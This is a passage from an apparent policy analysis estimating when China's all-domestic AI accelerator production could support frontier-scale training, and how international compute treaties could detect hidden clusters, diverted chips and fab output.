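where utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes into the model's own calculations. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100e running for 100 days perform 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. (This uses the H100's 16-bit rate, which is half its FP8 rate.) That is 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and five times its estimate for GPT-4.5, but only three-quarters of its estimate for Grok-3. A run the size of Grok 4 would take 146,000 H100e for 100 days.

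Companies may have done larger runs since then without outsiders knowing. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would need 730,000 H100e.

The simplest measure of frontier scale is a fixed 100,000 H100e. The largest single site reached that size in September 2024, and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China had about 130,000 H100e by January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

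A developer may need far less than any of these. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that some commentators call frontier-class, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The model activates only a small part of its network for each token. On his assumptions, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs (25,000 H100e) could finish such a run in 49 days (range 33 to 146). K3's developer hasn't disclosed how much text it trained on, so Cunningham used the figure for another Chinese model.

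### Lower utilisation on Ascend chips

That other model, LongCat 2.0, is the best evidence of how Chinese accelerators perform in a large training run. Its developer, Meituan, says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham infers from the chips' small memory that they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. Many 910Bs had foreign dies and memory, so the run is evidence about Chinese chip design and software but not about the domestic toolchain.

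Cunningham estimates that LongCat took 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations and 1.7 million accelerator-days. That works out to an average of 68 trillion useful operations per second per chip, about a sixth of what an H100 delivers at 40% utilisation. The whole cluster did the work of roughly 8,600 H100s at that utilisation. Part of the gap comes from the 910B's lower peak rate, which H100e already accounts for, and the rest comes from lower utilisation.

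Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for a tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends. He also assumes that a large cluster makes progress only 40 to 75% of the time because of failures, restarts and communication delays, which gives an effective utilisation of 12 to 22.5%. At those rates, a run the size of Grok 4 would need Ascends totalling 260,000 to 490,000 H100e for 100 days.

The upper figure is probably too pessimistic, because the 40% used for Nvidia's chips does not separately account for lost time and another of Cunningham's estimates implies a smaller penalty. He estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw arithmetic performance of a 950DT and eight to ten times its delivered training performance. One H100e of Ascends would then be worth 50 to 60% of one H100e of Nvidia chips in training, and the run would need about 230,000 to 290,000 H100e. For inference,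 which is running a finished model to answer users, the GB300's advantage is only about three to one.

Meituan has not published how long the run lasted or what utilisation it achieved. It says the run finished without a rollback, but nobody outside the company can check this. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but doesn't say from what level. Chinese engineers will have had several more years of practice by the time all-domestic chips exist, so the 30% figure could well be out of date by then.

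A developer with too few chips can also train for longer. With Ascends equivalent to 100,000 H100s, the same run would take between 260 and 490 days. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But a model that takes more than a year to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

### How a stock builds up

The accumulated stock follows from yearly output and the share of chips that drop out of use:

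this year's stock = last year's stock × (1 − loss rate) + this year's output

If China makes 50,000 H100e a year and loses 5% of its stock each year, the stock approaches 1 million H100e (50,000 ÷ 0.05) but never reaches it, because at that size yearly losses would equal yearly output. If output instead starts at 50,000 and doubles every year, the stock passes 1 million in the fifth year.

| Year | Stock with constant output | Stock with doubling output |
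|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 97,500 | 147,500 |
| 3 | 143,000 | 340,000 |
| 4 | 185,000 | 723,000 |
| 5 | 226,000 | 1,487,000 |
| 10 | 401,000 | – |

### Dates in the low, middle and high cases

The output cases give figures only for 2028, 2032 and 2036, so the dates below assume that output grows at a constant rate between those years. They also assume that the middle case starts in 2032, and that the low case starts in 2036 at 60,000 H100e and then grows as fast as the middle case did. The loss rate is 5%.

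| Target | H100e needed | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed threshold | 100,000 | 2037 | 2032 | 2029 |
| Run the size of Grok 4 in 100 days, at 40% utilisation | 146,000 | 2037 | 2032 | 2029 |
| The same run at Ascend utilisation | 260,000–490,000 | 2038–2039 | 2033 | 2030–2031 |
| Colossus 2 in August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 2040 | 2034 | 2032 |

In the middle case, the stock grows from 190,000 H100e at the end of 2032 to 1.1 million in 2034 and 4.2 million in 2036. The date a target is reached therefore depends more on when production starts than on the target's exact size. Matching Colossus 2 requires a stock 11 times as large as the fixed threshold but takes only two more years.

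Matching Colossus 2 in delivered training work would take longer. With the same penalty for Ascend utilisation, China would need 2.0 to 3.7 million H100e, which it would reach in 2035 or 2036 in the middle case.

These stocks start from zero, but China would still have many chips that are not all-domestic. At a 5% annual loss rate, about 580,000 of the 880,000 H100e that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would still be running in 2034.

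### Failures and useful life

The assumed 5% annual loss rate implies that the average accelerator lasts 20 years, which seems long for hardware that runs hot around the clock. If the loss rate were 20%, for an average life of five years, and output stayed at 50,000 H100e a year, the stock would never exceed 250,000 H100e. The loss rate matters much less when output grows quickly, because most of the stock is new. At 20%, the doubling example still passes 1 million in the fifth year, and the middle case reaches the size of Colossus 2 in 2035 instead of 2034.

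Owners also retire working chips once newer ones can do the same job for less money or power. When Epoch AI calculated the cost of training Grok 4, it based the chips' depreciation period on how fast hardware improves. With only domestic tools, China's hardware would improve more slowly, since SMIC's processes are gaining little density, so there would be good reason to keep old accelerators running. But chips from a new packaging line might fail sooner.

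Even a low chip failure rate disrupts training on a large cluster. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would contain 200,000 Ascend 950DTs. If 5% of them fail each year, one fails every 53 minutes, not counting temporary faults. One failed machine can hold up thousands of others. Developers save the model's state at intervals and restart from the last copy. If each failure sets training back ten minutes, the cluster loses almost a fifth of its time. A cluster the size of Colossus 2 would take 2.2 million 950DTs, and one would fail about every five minutes, too often to restart the whole cluster each time. The developer would need spare chips on standby and software that can swap them in without stopping the rest.

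### Power and interconnect

Ascend clusters use much more power than Colossus 2 for the same compute. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2. A building due in 2028, which Epoch AI assumes will hold 950DTs, would add 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e.

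At those two ratios, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 210 to 365 megawatts, which is no obstacle. Horinger should have 351 megawatts by 2028. Matching Colossus 2 would take 2.3 to 4.1 gigawatts, more than the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin with 2.26 gigawatts planned for 2028. The higher ratio may be too pessimistic, because Cunningham finds that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300. Still, China would probably have to spread a cluster of that size over several sites connected by long-distance data links.

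The network limits training even within one site. Huawei's planned 8,192-chip system has eight pods, each with 16 racks of 64 chips, and a further layer of switches connects the pods. Epoch AI expects a 15,488-chip system in late 2027. A cluster of 200,000 950DTs would need about 24 systems of the smaller size or 13 of the larger, and traffic between systems would have to use a separate network. Good design helps; Meituan grouped its machines into units of up to 48 with fast internal links, which it says raised training throughput by about 30%.

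China also can't simply combine its national stock of chips into one cluster. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other designers use different software, number formats and communication systems, and Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model on chips from several designers. The smaller designers' chips could still run experiments and inference, which would free Huawei's for the main training run.

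### Inference and other users

Most of the stock would be used for purposes other than a frontier-scale cluster. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, Epoch AI estimates, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

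If China's leading developer had 15% of the all-domestic stock and used half of that for research and training, those uses would get 7.5% of the total. For them to get 100,000 H100e, the country would need a stock of 1.3 million, which the middle case reaches in 2035 instead of 2032. Cunningham estimates that the final training run takes a fifth or less of the compute that goes into developing a model. A developer that needs its whole cluster for 100 days for the final run would therefore need it for about 500 days in total.

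Chinese companies are already competing for Huawei's chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt. At 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, filling it would take about 275,000 H100e, more than the middle case's entire output for 2032. A government could avoid this competition by assigning the chips to one project, but hospitals, banks and the armed forces would then have to use older chips or wait.

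### Moving and frozen targets

The dates in the table assume fixed targets, but so far the targets have grown. Epoch AI calculates that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has more than tripled each year. In the middle case, China's stock only about doubles between 2034 and 2035. If the record kept growing at its recent rate, China's stock would fall further behind it every year.

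The record cluster size can't keep tripling, since that would put more than 20 billion H100e at one site by the end of 2034. But it could grow much more slowly and still stay far ahead of China's all-domestic stock. Meta's Hyperion site in the United States should have about 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. If the record then grew by 50% a year, it would reach 95 million by the start of 2036, when China's entire all-domestic stock would be 2.2 million in the middle case and 14 million in the high case. Both stocks would be growing slightly faster than the record, but at those rates they would need about two more decades to catch up.

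If an agreement froze the largest site at its 2026 size, China would catch up in 2034 in the middle case. If it froze the largest site at the 3.7 million planned for early 2028, China would catch up in 2036, or in 2033 in the high case. Reaching the agreement a year and a half later would more than triple the size China had to match, but China would catch up only about two years later because its output would be growing quickly by then.

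Without growth, even a fixed target may be out of reach. If output in the low case stayed at 60,000 H100e a year, matching Colossus 2 would take 51 years at a 5% loss rate and would be impossible at 6%.

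## Whether the volume would matter under a treaty

In the middle case, China makes 190,000 H100e of all-domestic chips in its first year of production. A developer would need less than 1% of that to break the strictest training limit in the main treaty proposals, but more than the whole year's output to break the loosest. Whether the volume matters therefore depends mostly on what the treaty limits and how low the limit is.

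### The limits in existing proposals

A treaty could cap the computing power that anyone may run in one place or without supervision. It could cap the number of operations used to train a single model. Or it could set no cap and require large users of compute to show they follow agreed safety rules.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty with both kinds of cap. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster with more than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the draft allows, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many.

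*How to Catch a GPU* lists thresholds from three other 2025 proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts all four sets of limits into H100e, assuming a 100-day training run at 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit rate.

| Proposal | Training banned above | H100e needed to reach that limit | Limits on computing power |
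|---|---:|---:|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 290 | Monitoring above 16 H100e |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | Licence above 100 H100e, ban above 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | Licence above 1,000 H100e, ban above 100,000 |

*A Narrow Path* caps computing power much more tightly than it caps training. The largest cluster it allows, 10,000 H100e, would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

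*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how governments could check compliance with rules that don't cap compute. One such rule might require developers to test, before deploying a new model widely, whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. The methods cover only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker and colleagues note that governments could raise the threshold to hundreds of thousands of chips, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

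### How much hidden compute would defeat each rule

About 290 H100e, or 590 Ascend 950DTs, would be enough to exceed a training cap of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. China would produce that many in 14 hours at the middle case's first-year rate, or in two days at the low case's 2036 rate. Even at the poor yields assumed for an early all-domestic line, one slow Chinese scanner could expose the logic and memory wafers for these chips in about four days of running. Ascends probably achieve lower utilisation in training, so the number needed could be two or three times higher, but that would still be a tiny part of a year's output.

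A cap of 10²⁷ operations is much harder to break. In the middle case, China would accumulate 290,000 H100e during 2033 and would have to use every chip in a single run. At the utilisation estimated for Ascends, it might not have enough chips until 2034.

Verifiers would want a margin of safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that verification should aim to make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. By that standard, verifiers could allow no more than about three H100e to escape supervision under the 10²⁴ cap, or 2,900 under the 10²⁷ cap. The middle case would produce 2,900 H100e in six days. The standard is demanding, and the paper adds that weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

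The 16-H100e limit on unsupervised clusters is even easier to exceed. It also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, so 14 Ascend 950DTs would exceed it even though their computing power is only seven H100e. One logic wafer and about five memory wafers would be enough to make them. But a single hidden cluster of this size would do little harm. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even with the faster 8-bit format and 50% utilisation. The danger comes from hiding many such clusters and linking them together.

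A treaty that only monitors large projects can tolerate much more hidden compute. If a high-end chip has five times the arithmetic speed of a 950DT, as Cunningham estimates for Nvidia's GB300, then 5,000 of them equal 12,500 H100e. In the middle case, China would produce that much in 24 days, but a hidden cluster of that size would be about a hundredth the size of the largest AI site of 2026, and its owner would struggle to train a model near the frontier. At a threshold of 200,000 such chips, China would not have enough compute until the end of 2033 in the middle case. By then, high-end chips will probably be faster, which would raise the threshold in H100e.

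### Finding hidden chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100e of Nvidia hardware. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

All-domestic clusters would be somewhat easier to find because they would use more power for the same compute. At the power use estimated for Huawei's Horinger site, 10 megawatts would support only 2,800 to 4,800 H100e. But the 290 H100e needed to break the strictest training cap would draw about one megawatt at most, and a data centre of that size can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a cluster of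 even 100,000 H100e, though it describes this as difficult.

A government could also divide a large training run among many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of 20 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s, together doing the work of one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30% more, a state determined to break the treaty could afford it.

This splitting is one reason to track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify* counts fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips, but warns that the success of tracking depends partly on whether "alternative chip production pathways become viable". An all-domestic Chinese toolchain would be one of these pathways.

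Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared clusters as a separate task from checking what declared clusters do. A violator will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if thousands of chips are elsewhere. To catch large diversions, they propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Sampling can reveal that many chips are missing, but a diversion of a few hundred could easily go undetected.

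### The argument that the output is too small and too late

In the middle case, the all-domestic toolchain's output in 2032 is less than 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Chinese fabs with imported tools will probably make far more than that domestic output every year until 2032, so any treaty that covers China has to deal with their chips first.

Many existing chips are also hard to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named company. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government that wanted 290 H100e for a secret project wouldn't need a new toolchain to get them.

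Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a hidden cluster can train the same model however many chips there are elsewhere. They were replying to the argument that new production will soon far exceed the existing stock of chips, but their reasoning also applies to China's all-domestic output. Its small share of the world total is reassuring only under a treaty that aims to keep hidden projects behind the frontier.

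All-domestic production would also matter more the longer a treaty lasts, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. If a hidden stock of 100,000 smuggled H100s lost 20% of its chips each year, about 11,000 would be left after ten years and 1,200 after 20. At a 5% loss rate, 36,000 would still be running after 20 years. Imported scanners would also run short of parts over that time, but a domestic toolchain could keep making new chips and scanners.

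### What algorithmic progress does to a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify* and Scher and colleagues both use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. The estimate predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the current rate could be quite different.

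Suppose training a model in 2026 takes 146,000 H100e for 100 days, about as much compute as the Grok 4 run. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, training an equally capable model in 2032 would take about 200 H100e (146,000 ÷ 3⁶) for 100 days. The middle case's first-year output could then support 950 such runs at once. A stock that looks harmless when governments sign the treaty could therefore become dangerous without growing, which is the strongest reason to take a small output seriously.

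But at that rate the treaty would probably have failed before the all-domestic chips arrived. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to cut the 16-H100e limit by two-thirds each year, and it would fall below a single H100e by the third year. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and they doubt anyone could monitor them. If 200 H100e were enough in 2032, a violator could collect them almost anywhere.

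The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. If the restrictions worked perfectly, training the model would still take 146,000 H100e in 2032, most of the middle case's output for that year. If they only slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take about 13,000. Collecting that many from smugglers and second-hand dealers without being noticed would be hard, but it is only 7% of the all-domestic output. Domestic production would matter most if the research limits worked fairly well but not completely.

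Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would reduce the 290,000 H100e corresponding to a 10²⁷ cap to about 40,000. Regulators could lower the cap in response, but hidden chips would become more useful immediately.

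Algorithmic progress matters less under a treaty that only monitors, because declared developers benefit from it too. *Mechanisms to Verify* points out that if everyone has the same methods, those with the most compute will still have the most capable models. A hidden project could match an older frontier model but would remain behind the current frontier. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They think monitoring could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

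### Warning time after a withdrawal

If China openly left a treaty, other countries would have some time to respond before it finished training a banned model. How much time would depend first on the chips China already had. Scher and colleagues propose letting countries keep their chips in monitored facilities and use them for permitted work, and they acknowledge that this could make a breakout quick. A country with 1 million H100e in those facilities could expel the inspectors and perform 10²⁷ operations in about a month at 40% utilisation.

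New production would matter more if the treaty had removed or disabled the existing chips. Suppose Chinese fabs had stopped making accelerators and needed five months from the first wafer to the first finished chip, and that training took another 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations would then take about eight months from the first wafer at any output considered here, because it needs so few chips. A run of 10²⁷ would take 5.6 years at 60,000 H100e a year, 2.2 years at 190,000 and ten months at 2.1 million, the middle case's output for 2036. Restarting a fab could add many months to each of these times.

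The draft allows the United States and China to jointly limit yearly chip production, so that a country replaces old chips without building up a reserve. A country with 1 million H100e that loses 5% a year would need 50,000 replacements a year. Making 290,000 at that rate would take almost six years. But the limit would give little extra warning as long as the existing chips still worked.

Where the tools came from would matter most if China broke from the treaty, because fabs with Dutch scanners might lose foreign service while an all-domestic fab could continue to expand. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds a chip supply chain and then withdraws. Under their draft treaty, even a sale of lithography equipment within a member country would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Aishengna would therefore need American consent to deliver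 scanners to SMIC for making AI chips.

### Monitoring Chinese fabs

The best reply to concerns about an all-domestic toolchain is that inspectors can count the wafers that enter a fab and the dies, memory stacks and finished packages that leave, whoever built its machines. The draft treaty would halt AI chip production at any plant where they can't do this. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of designated missile plants around the clock and weigh or sometimes X-ray departing vehicles.

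A fab would be much harder to hide than a data centre. Even if a lower threshold made simpler fabs useful, they would be larger and easier to find than the clusters they supplied, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. They would also need many engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

Inspectors could keep their own records at the Chinese scanner factory instead of relying on ASML's sales records. Each early Chinese scanner could support roughly 13,000 to 28,000 H100e a year if a fab split the scanner's time between logic and memory, so inspectors would need to account for every machine. That seems manageable at 20 or 30 machines a year, provided they have access to the factory.

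Small diversions from a declared fab are a more serious problem. Under the 10²⁴ cap, a violator would need only one in every 650 chips from the middle case's first-year output. Low yields make diverted chips easier to hide. If a wafer has 143 logic dies and only 18 work, the fab discards 125, and a dishonest operator could label a few good dies as defective. The draft treats broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Applying the same rule to rejected dies would close much of this gap, but inspectors would have to track millions of dies.

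Inspectors could count HBM stacks as a second check, but not for chips like the Ascend 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM. Scher and colleagues suggest treating a large amount of HBM as one sign that a chip is meant for AI, so inspectors would also need to examine a 950PR's logic. The draft's definition of advanced chips also covers older processes, back to the 28 nm class.

Inspectors could also count chips more easily than they could trust the chips' own records. Baker and colleagues discuss security features inside a chip that could record its work or stop it from running banned programs. American inspectors might not trust such features in a chip that Huawei designed and SMIC made, just as Chinese inspectors might not trust Nvidia's. This problem exists whatever tools the fab uses. Separate devices that both governments have examined could measure a chip's power use or network traffic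 instead, but they help only if inspectors know where the chip is.

### Agreement between the United States and China

Foreign inspectors would need an agreement with Beijing to enter Chinese fabs. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, although the two countries had agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. They sketched a gradual path that begins with joint declarations, then adds secure communication channels and confidential exchanges about data centres. Talks on training caps and chip production come only in the third stage. Until then, Chinese fabs could operate without foreign inspectors, who would later have to find the accelerators already made.
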